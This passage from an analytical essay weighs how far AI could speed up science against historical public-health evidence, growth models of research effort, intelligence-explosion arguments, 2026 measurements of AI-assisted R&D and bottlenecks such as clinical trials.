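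Even if the result is only roughly right, it is evidence against the view that medicine did little before the 1930s. It also shows how quickly a discovery could save lives when the state paid for the drug, doctors injected it, and families didn't have to change their daily habits. The drug spread more slowly elsewhere. In 1900 diphtheria still caused 11% of deaths between the ages of one and four in the parts of the United States that registered deaths.

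### The long delay over milk

Milk took much longer. Pasteur invented pasteurization in the 1860s to preserve wine. The American standard for milk in 1916 was to hold it at 145°F (63°C) for half an hour, which kills dangerous bacteria, and then cool it quickly. This was cheap, costing less than half a cent a gallon in 1922. Before pasteurization, city customers often got milk that was two or three days old, unrefrigerated, and touched by many unwashed hands.

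Even so, Detroit did not require pasteurization until 1915, and San Francisco did not until 1939. At first, health campaigners mostly asked mothers to heat milk at home. Measures that put the burden on farmers met resistance. When Chicago required tuberculosis tests for dairy cows in 1908, farmers persuaded the state legislature to ban such rules.

Feigenbaum, Hoehn-Velasco and Wahlers (2026), in *Milk Pasteurization and Mortality*, compared American cities before and after they made pasteurization compulsory, using data from 1905 to 1936. They found that the laws cut deaths by 16% across a group of diseases that milk can carry, and estimated that this prevented 800 to 1,200 deaths a year. Typhoid cases and deaths fell by about a third, nearly as much as water filtration reduced them.

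But the laws had little effect on infant mortality or total mortality. Typhoid accounted for only about 2% of deaths in large cities in 1900, so even a big reduction in typhoid would barely have changed the total. The infant result is more surprising, because reformers blamed dirty milk for tens of thousands of infant deaths a year.

The likely explanation is that many parents were already boiling milk or buying it pasteurized. Infant mortality tended to fall as more of a city's milk was pasteurized, with or without a law, although this evidence is only suggestive. If the explanation is right, studies of the laws miss much of the benefit of the discovery, because many parents had acted on it before their governments did.

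### How far discovery went by itself

Germ theory by itself saved few American children in its first decades. By 1900, scientists had identified many of the most dangerous bacteria, but doctors had only two effective drugs against infection, antitoxin and smallpox vaccine. The vaccine was a century old and had been developed without germ theory. Yet in a 1930 national survey, only 21% of preschool-age children in cities and 7% in the countryside had received it.

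The large gains came when people paid for the new methods or did the work they required. Alsan and Goldin estimate in *Watersheds in Child Mortality* that clean water and sewers together accounted for about a third of the fall in child mortality in Massachusetts between 1880 and 1920. The two worked best in combination, presumably because clean water helps less when sewage still contaminates the places where children live and play. Anderson's study couldn't measure this combined effect because nearly all its cities had sewers before the study period began.

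More recent evidence from Mexico supports the same conclusion. In 1991 the government rapidly expanded the chlorination of city water, more than 80 years after Jersey City first tried it. *Urban Water Disinfection and Mortality Decline in Developing Countries* (2017) estimates that the programme cut children's deaths from diarrhoeal disease by 37 to 48%. The programme worked less well where water pipes were old or people lacked proper sanitation.

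## Whether AI can multiply research effort

Germ theory saved lives only when people acted on it, but somebody had to discover it first. The most ambitious supporters of AI expect it to speed up discovery by greatly increasing the amount of research the world does. Whether more research would have that effect depends on how much discovery the extra effort produces, a relationship economists describe with an equation.

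### The ideas equation

$$g = \delta\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. The yearly growth rate of $A$ is $g$, $S$ is research effort, roughly the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how the speed of progress scales with the number of researchers. It is usually below 1 because some researchers duplicate each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.7 times as fast, and 100 times as many make it about 32 times as fast. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If $\beta$ is 3, then once technology has doubled, the same number of researchers produce only an eighth of the previous growth rate.

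Growth stays steady only if rising effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty. If effort grows at rate $g_S$, then $S^\lambda$ grows at $\lambda g_S$, while $A^{-\beta}$ shrinks at $\beta g$. Setting these equal gives

$$g = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_S$$

With the values above, $\lambda/\beta$ is 0.25. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 1% a year and doubles in about 70 years. If effort grows by 40% a year, technology grows by 10% a year and doubles in about seven. If effort stops growing, technology's growth rate gradually falls towards zero.

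By contrast, if the number of researchers rises tenfold overnight and then resumes growing at 4% a year, progress is 5.6 times as fast at first but gradually slows to 1% a year. Technology ends up $10^{0.25}$, or about 1.8, times as advanced as it would have been without the jump, a gain equal to nearly 60 years of progress at that rate.

The 40% example assumes that effort keeps growing at that rate, which means a 29-fold increase every decade. It also assumes that the exponents stay the same at levels of effort nobody has observed. The result holds only after technological growth has settled at its new rate, and the equation leaves out laboratories, trials and everything else that research needs besides researchers.

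### Evidence from populations and computer chips

The economist Michael Kremer tested an early version of the idea in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). As in Galor's theory, population and technology drove each other's growth for most of history, so he could use population as a stand-in for technology and check whether larger populations grew faster. Using estimates going back to one million BC, he found that the growth rate of world population rose roughly in proportion to its size until birth rates began to fall in the later twentieth century.

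Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another about 12,000 years ago. By 1500, the Old World had far more people per square kilometre than the Americas, which in turn had far more than Australia. The people of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. This fits the idea that larger populations produce more inventions, though Henrich's model, in which small groups lose skills, predicts something similar. The comparison also covers only five regions, the Old World had better crops and animals for farming, and the early population figures are largely guesswork. Still, Kremer's theory explains accelerating progress through more cognitive labour alone, without anyone becoming more able.

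In its simplest form, his model sets $\lambda$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0, so doubling the number of people would permanently double the growth rate. The twentieth century doesn't fit this prediction. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that American research effort had risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while growth had not sped up. *Research productivity*, the rate of technical progress per unit of research effort, must therefore have fallen steeply. The fall may be smaller than it looks if many inventors of the 1930s worked outside the laboratories that the statistics cover.

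Computer chips are their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. But sustaining that growth took 18 times as much research effort at the end as at the beginning, so research productivity fell 18-fold. The philosopher David Thorstad collects similar cases in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He reports that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Stricter safety rules probably explain some of that fall.

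The chip figures look less discouraging next to how much chips improved. Research productivity fell 18-fold over 43 years, or about 7% a year, while the number of transistors grew 35% a year. If $\lambda$ is 1, that makes $\beta$ about 0.2. On the same assumption, Bloom and his co-authors estimate a $\beta$ of 3.1 for the whole American economy. A doubling of chip density therefore made further progress only about 15% harder, while a doubling of the economy's technology made it more than eight times harder. The two doublings aren't directly comparable, but the contrast matters for applying the equation to AI, because improving software may be more like improving chips than like improving the whole economy.

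### Does a smarter researcher count as more effort?

Bloom and his co-authors measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so a scientist who costs twice as much counts as two. This treats ability as extra labour, which is reasonable when a better researcher simply does the same work in less time. Even then, one researcher who works ten times as fast gets more done than ten ordinary researchers, who partly duplicate each other's work. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, the ten get only 5.6 times as much done as one ordinary researcher, rather than ten times.

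In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares the help researchers now get from AI to living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. She doubts that any number of new hires could have helped an AI company as much.

More people can't always make up for less ability. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat "the world", tens of thousands of people who voted on moves that four strong players had suggested. A scientist who sees what no committee would see is more like Kasparov than like a fast worker. This kind of ability fits better in $\delta$, since it gets more progress from the same effort. The drug company's chemists did this when they got better at picking candidates. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, doubling $\delta$ achieves as much as multiplying the number of researchers by about 2.5.

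One can usually convert ability into an equivalent number of ordinary researchers, but not for a problem that no number of them would ever solve. Historical data are little help in estimating how much greater-than-human ability would add, because all the researchers in Kremer's and Bloom's data were human.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought use the equation to argue that AI could fit a century of technical progress into less than ten years. Their argument relies mostly on the growth of cognitive labour. They measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to make the same contribution.

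Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year. In early 2025, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year, and the computing power available for running models was growing 2.5-fold. If both trends continued, companies could run 25 times as many equally able AI researchers each year as the year before. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does little of the world's research. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within two decades, total effort starts to grow many times faster than before.

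They then ask how much research effort would have to grow to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They set $\lambda$ to 0.75 and $\beta$ to 2.4, a ratio of about 0.31, so 4% annual growth in effort gives the normal 1.25% growth in technology. Progress ten times as fast needs effort to grow by 40% a year. It also needs an initial jump in effort, or technology would take too long to reach the new pace. Raising the growth rate tenfold at once takes $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5, times as much effort. Ten years of 40% growth then multiply this by 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold.

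In their conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped the growth of training runs and AI doesn't speed up its own development. Once AI research effort reaches the human level, it still grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that technology would become 50 times as advanced, which would normally take more than 300 years.

Ten million is so much more than 620 that the argument could hold despite large errors in most of its inputs, but it is much more sensitive to the form of the equation. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an alternative, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which growth depends on the logarithm of effort. Both versions can give the same result for a small increase in effort today. But with ten million times as much effort, and before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, progress would be about 180,000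 times faster in the original version and only 13 times faster in the logarithmic one. A thirteenfold increase is just enough for a century of progress in a decade, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear once ideas also get harder to find.

Nobody knows which shape is right, because research effort grew only a few tens of times over the period the historical data cover. It's also unclear whether $\lambda$ would be the same for AI. One study they cite attributes about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers to a fall in average ability as the profession grew. Identical copies of a model wouldn't have this problem, but they may share the same blind spots and try the same things. Extra machine thinking doesn't automatically help, since adding weaker bots to the Metaculus forecasting team made it perform worse.

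MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. That seems too confident, but their argument makes a large acceleration plausible if AI can take over nearly all the thinking in research. They also point out that the acceleration could be very uneven. Progress could average a century across fields because of gains in mathematics, computer science and other fields that depend little on experiments, even if medicine didn't advance at all, so it wouldn't necessarily lengthen people's lives.

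### When AI improves AI

Research effort could grow faster still if AI systems that do research improved AI, and the improved systems were then better at research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the central question in the debate is how much further ability a gain in thinking ability yields when used to produce more. He calls these gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

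Suppose that AI software twice as good supplies twice as much research effort on AI software. In the ideas equation, each doubling of effort eventually improves the software by a factor of $2^{\lambda/\beta}$. If $\lambda/\beta$ is 0.5, an initial doubling leads to further improvements by factors of 1.41, 1.19 and so on, and the software ends up four times as good as it was at the start. If the ratio is above the threshold of 1, each improvement is larger than the last, and progress accelerates until something else stops it.

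Yudkowsky compares the threshold to the one in a nuclear reactor. In the first reactor, in 1942, each neutron led to an average of only 1.0006 new ones, yet the reaction doubled every two minutes. He describes the outcome below the threshold as a "fizzle", in which millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only slightly more than one. He argues instead for an intelligence explosion, for two main reasons. Human evolution doesn't seem to have needed ever greater effort to produce more capable brains. Human economic growth may also be a poor guide to AI progress, because people have never been able to use the proceeds of their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, as an AI could.

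The second argument is the better one. The first concerns how easily natural selection improved brains, which may have little to do with how easily engineers can improve software. And much of what humans achieved with larger brains came from learning from one another over many generations, so better brains don't explain all of it.

Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion that would leave machines as far above humans as humans are above mice. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its supporters have offered very little. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, argued that small differences in ability lead to large differences in design, citing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer when an average person could not have. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy ideas to find, can't show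 that returns stay high.

Thorstad also points out a mistake in a model by fellow philosopher Nick Bostrom, which assumed that roughly constant effort had produced the steady improvement of computers. In fact, effort on chips had risen 18-fold. Thorstad adds that ideas get harder to find because of the problems themselves, so an AI would face the same difficulty as people.

That is right, but it doesn't settle whether the loop would die out, because the equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.2, the ratio for chips is about 5, far above the threshold. If better chips had automatically brought a proportional increase in chip research, including everything that research needs, progress would have accelerated. For the whole economy the ratio is about 0.3, well below the threshold. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that doubling research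 effort generally more than doubled performance in several kinds of software, and they put the chance of a self-sustaining software loop at roughly even.

Thorstad also objects that computing power has grown exponentially while performance has improved only linearly, for example in chess ratings and weather prediction. Computers now have 33 million times as many transistors on a chip as in 1972, but it would be odd to call them 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good reason to doubt simple extrapolations from hardware to ability. Chess ratings are a less convincing example, because every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in those odds. The objection also weakens the century-in-a-decade argument less, because in that argument extra computing power mainly adds more researchers of the same ability.

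Thorstad's remaining objections, about bottlenecks and physical limits, don't depend on how productive thinking is. Much of his case against godlike machines can therefore be correct even if AI greatly speeds up research.

### Measurements in late 2026

AI companies are the first place to look for such an effect because they use their own models to build the next ones. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including how much of its research and development AI performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into types. Claude investigated how people carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had taken over that work, on a scale from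 no involvement to full autonomy.

In August 2026 Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that it did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

The rise is too large to dismiss, but Claude was rating its own role, and the index measures only who does the work, not whether it gets done faster. A company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and still have to wait for the rest.

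Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

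| How METR measured the acceleration | Speed relative to the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Better methods can also speed up AI progress. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR accepts that factors other than AI labour probably contributed in late 2025.

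Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help competitors.

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, reasons that part of a model's improvement comes from larger training runs, so progress in methods must have become two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in methods is the square root of the speed-up in researchers' work, so researchers must be four to nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as people use them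 up faster, so she estimates that researchers are about ten times as fast.

Other estimates of the speed-up needed differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about five times, and criticises an Anthropic estimate that implied a figure closer to 40.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to support Cotra. But METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in May and found the results weak evidence because of the small sample, the wording of the questions, and people's poor judgment of how much AI speeds them up. Counting code has problems too. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, a reader objected to Kwa that people can use code that is easy to produce to test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

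METR's estimate is better evidence than either, because it is based on what the models can do. But it covers only one company and relies on benchmarks where the best models are nearing the top score, and METR says it is uncertain how well those scores reflect ability in the wider world. AI research is also an unusually favourable field for AI, since a program can often test an idea on a computer and score the result within hours or days.

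Cotra notes that simply extrapolating the acceleration, with each gain speeding up the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. The extrapolation requires AI research to be above the threshold for a self-sustaining loop. Even below that threshold, a jump in research effort would double the pace for a while, and one year of data can't distinguish between the two cases.

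## What limits the gains from more intelligence

Few sciences can test ideas as quickly as AI research. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and doctors to see whether patients live longer. Faster thinking doesn't shorten those waits by itself, so the doubling of pace that METR measured at Anthropic may not extend to the fields that matter most for health and wealth.

Economists ask how much extra output one more worker or machine would bring if everything else stayed the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, applies this idea to intelligence. He uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

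He imagines millions of copies of an AI model, each more able than a Nobel laureate in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. That would be a vast increase in both cognitive ability and cognitive labour. He lists five things that could still hold it back:

- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
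- *Data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Complexity.* Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can today.
- *Human constraints.* These include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
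- *Physical law.* Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei doubts that such an AI would transform the world within days, but he also rejects the idea that extra intelligence would add very little because other factors already limit the pace of progress.

### How a bottleneck works

Suppose a research project consists of thinking followed by experiments, and that each takes half the time today. Let $C$ be the speed of thinking and $E$ the speed of experiments, both equal to 1 at present. Output is then

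$$Y = \frac{2}{1/C + 1/E}$$

If thinking becomes ten times as fast and experiments don't speed up, output rises from 1 to only 1.82, because experiments now take up most of the time. Even infinitely fast thinking would raise output only to 2. With $C$ at 10, doubling the speed of experiments as well would raise output to 3.33.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after an engineer who used the same reasoning in 1967 to show how little a program gains from extra processors when part of it has to run in sequence. The limit on the gains from more intelligence depends on what share of the time was spent thinking to begin with.

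| Share of time spent thinking today | Output if thinking is 10 times as fast | Output with unlimited thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 100 |

The formula assumes that thinking can never replace experiments, but it often can, as when an engineer calculates whether a beam will hold. If an hour of thinking could always replace an hour of experiments, output would be $(C+E)/2$. Thinking ten times as fast would then raise output from 1 to 5.5, and output would have no ceiling. Cotra's estimate for AI research used a case in between, $\sqrt{CE}$, where a tenfold increase in thinking raises output to 3.16. Output has no ceiling in this case either, but increasing it tenfold takes a hundredfold increase in thinking.

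Better thinking can also make experiments faster or more informative. Suppose $E$ grows with the square root of $C$. If thinking becomes 100 times as fast, experiments become ten times as fast, and the original formula gives an output of 18.2, compared with 1.98 if $E$ stays fixed at 1.

Amodei expects something like this. He thinks the other factors will severely limit what intelligence can do at first, but that AI will increasingly find ways around them. For instance, it might develop tests on cell cultures that give the same information as animal experiments. Much of the disagreement about AI and science is therefore about how strongly $E$ responds to $C$, which is hard to measure in advance.

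### Fifty years of medicine in five

Amodei predicts that AI could deliver in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology and medicine that would otherwise take 50 to 100. He bases this on the claim that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as better microscopes, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes.

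Dario Amodei thinks more able researchers could make discoveries like CRISPR gene editing at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many came out of small projects that nobody expected much from, so money wasn't the main constraint. Some could also have come years earlier. Amodei says scientists knew of CRISPR in the 1980s, as part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.

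The history of CRISPR supports him less than he suggests. Japanese researchers noticed the repeated stretches of DNA in 1987, but nobody knew what they were for. By 2005 others had sequenced enough viruses for biologists to recognise that the DNA between the repeats came from viruses. Experiments confirmed the link to immunity in 2007, and the editing tool followed in 2012. Even a cleverer scientist in 1990 would have lacked the data, so researchers spent much of those 25 years waiting for measurements.

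Amodei's arithmetic also assumes that the rest of biology speeds up as much as the big discoveries do. If the discoveries behind half of all progress came ten times as fast and the other half didn't speed up, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast. He answers that the rest mostly follows from the big discoveries.

He is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, but he is open to 1,000 years in a decade. These views are consistent if experiments have to happen in sequence. Suppose every new cure needs four rounds of experiments, each lasting a year. No amount of intelligence would produce a cure in the first three years, but a thousand teams working in parallel could produce a thousand cures by the end of the fourth. They would need about a thousand times as many laboratories, animals and patients as one team, which more intelligence doesn't directly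 supply.

Clinical trials are the most obvious obstacle. Amodei thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and the statistics bear him out to some extent. To have a good chance of detecting a difference $d$ between the death rates of treated and untreated patients, a trial needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

patients in each group, where $p$ is the average death rate. A drug that cuts deaths from 50% to 45% needs about 1,600 patients in each group. One that cuts them from 50% to 10% needs about 20. Regulators also move faster when a treatment clearly works. They approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough.

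But smaller trials aren't always shorter. Researchers testing a drug meant to prevent dementia 20 years later can recruit a few hundred volunteers quickly, but they still have to wait to see whether it works, unless they find an early sign in the blood or brain that reliably predicts the disease. Amodei, who thinks AI might double the human lifespan, concedes in a footnote that it could do so within the decade without anyone being able to tell by then.

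### Whether intelligence has an upper bound

All of this assumes that thinking itself can keep improving. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of AI ability, doubts that it can improve much. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, taking into account what the learner already knew and how much experience it needed.

In posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet concludes from this that intelligence has a best possible value. He describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio", the rate at which a learner turns experience into skill. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where further polishing makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

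A guessing game illustrates such a bound. Someone picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and you ask yes-or-no questions to find it. If you ask about one number at a time, you will need about 500 questions on average. If you halve the range each time, you will need at most ten. No strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 numbers. A player smart enough to think of halving the range therefore saves hundreds of questions on average, but being any smarter can't bring the guaranteed maximum below ten.

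Chollet thinks that clever people are fairly close to the upper bound on intelligence, though not quite at it. He grants that machines will also be faster and have unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but says people can mostly get these advantages from notebooks, computers and other tools.

It is much less clear that people are generally close to the bound than that a bound exists. In a personal blog post, *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell argues that human minds may be nearly optimal only for the kinds of problem our ancestors faced. People can think about only a handful of things at once. Someone who writes down 500 variables in a notebook still has to relate them to each other a few at a time. Towell's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. A protein's shape depends on how hundreds or thousands of its parts affect one another at the same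 time, and biologists with supercomputers had tried for decades to predict it.

This is a good objection to the claim about notebooks, but AlphaFold also partly supports Chollet. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that people had already worked out in laboratories, and learning from so many examples isn't a sign of especially efficient learning.

If Chollet is right, the bound applies to cognitive ability as he defines it, but it doesn't limit cognitive labour. A machine that learned no more from each experiment than a good scientist does, but thought 100 times as fast and ran as a million copies, would still greatly increase $C$ in the bottleneck formula.

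### What machines could add without being cleverer

Smith takes Chollet's idea seriously and had suggested something similar a year earlier. He had noticed that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but would probably sound like any fairly smart person when asked where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody could be much better than that at choosing lunch. Even so, Smith gives three reasons why AI could bring large gains without being much more intelligent than people.

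The simplest is copying, since companies can go on adding data centres and robots even while birth rates fall, as Smith, Rudolf and Florence all point out. Modern workers have far more machinery than premodern farmers, who had a few tools and animals, and in replies to readers on Noahpinion, Smith describes AI as a continuation of that trend. He doesn't expect output to explode, because people stop adding machines of any kind once another one isn't worth its cost. In the bottleneck formula, extra data centres raise only $C$, but robots that can work in laboratories would also raise $E$.

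His second reason concerns *tacit knowledge*, skill that people have but can't write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. If one of them were as large as Germany, Smith writes, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. He says that not even Zeiss's employees can fully explain how the company does it. The skill consists of many small tricks spread across the workforce, so rivals can't steal it by hacking a computer or hiring a few engineers. Chinese refiners of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, have built up the same kind of advantage over four decades.

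In an essay he calls speculative, Smith suggests that firms could use cameras and sensors to record everything their workers do, then let AI find the tricks workers use and propose improvements. This would make skills easier to copy, which in Henrich's model of how groups lose skills can matter as much as having many more learners. It could help lagging firms and poorer countries most. But the sensors would have to capture what matters, and someone would still have to try each improvement in a real factory, where a failed batch costs money.

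Smith's third and most ambitious idea is *cloud laws*, his term for regularities that are too complicated for anyone to understand or explain but that a machine could still use. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer talk like a person, but language models learned to do it without anyone finding such rules. Smith wonders whether plasma, turbulence and even economies follow similar patterns. If they do, he thinks Chollet is wrong to expect groups of people with ordinary tools to keep up with such machines, because people can share only the patterns they can put into words.

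Protein shapes seem to be a real example, but it is harder to be optimistic about economies. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text, whereas there has been only one world economy, and its statistics cover a few hundred years at best. A pattern in past data also may not hold when a government acts on it, just as moving a barometer's needle doesn't stop a storm.

### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

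Smith observes that AI began doing mathematicians' work before it began doing truck drivers' work. An AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, and Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. Meanwhile, slightly more Americans work as long-haul truck drivers than a decade ago.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

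Medicine is much slower. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. Phase 3 is the large trial that regulators usually want to see before approving a drug. According to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

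Insilico took about 18 months to find a biological target and choose a molecule. It first gave the drug to people in 2021. If the drug is approved in 2030, human testing will have taken about nine of the eleven years. An AI that designed the molecule instantly would have shortened the process by about a seventh.

The main difference between these cases seems to be how quickly and safely people can find out whether an answer is right. A computer can check a proof within a day, and failed attempts hurt nobody and can even help train the next model. Testing a drug takes years, and a failure can harm patients. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, says AI is at its best where answers are easy to verify and the gaps between known facts are easy to fill in, but that reasoning "doesn't produce new facts", which people have to get from the world.

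The speed of progress varies within subjects as well as between them. Protein shape prediction advanced quickly because biologists had already built up an archive of known shapes. Progress in trucking is slow because mistakes can be fatal, even though anyone can see at once whether a truck has stayed on the road.

AI has also improved quickly at some messier work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients once paid for, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of the company's Opus 5.5. No program can verify design work the way Lean verifies a proof,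 but a person can judge it within minutes, which is much faster than a clinical trial.

Rapid progress in a field won't necessarily make people richer, either. Mathematicians had spent decades proving theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, so its proof confirmed much earlier work without changing what engineers can build.

### The productivity statistics

If AI were already transforming the economy, output per hour of work should be growing unusually fast. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in six years. But single quarters are erratic. These are the longer comparisons:

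| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
| --- | --- |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth has recovered from a slow period to near its long-run average. AI may have contributed, but the recovery period began three years before ChatGPT, and manufacturing output per hour fell by 0.1% over the last year. Revisions can also be as large as the differences in growth that matter here. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, published in November, reported growth over the last year that was 0.3 percentage points lower.

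Earlier technologies took a long time to show up in these figures. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electricity did little for productivity in American factories until the 1920s. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, as the economic historian Paul David described in 1990, and this change didn't require more advanced motors.

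### Institutions and the pace of change

The computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to follow a similar course. They think AI will transform society and keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of the transformation to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the spread of AI lags decades behind its invention.

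Kapoor and his co-authors criticise people who believe superintelligence will remove every obstacle. They also criticise people who treat existing rules and professions as fixed and use them to keep the technology out, even where it would help, as with self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They want people to ask how to remove the bottleneck. For instance, if clinical trials hold up new drugs, people could ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently.

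They cite Amodei's forecast as an example of the first view, which is a little unfair, since he lists laws, habits and clinical trials among his limiting factors. Both sides agree on what the obstacles are but disagree about how long they will last, and the history of medicine gives some support to each. Massachusetts was giving out diphtheria antitoxin free within five years of its discovery, but San Francisco didn't require pasteurized milk until about 75 years after Pasteur invented the process. Amodei points out that new drugs usually get used once they are approved.

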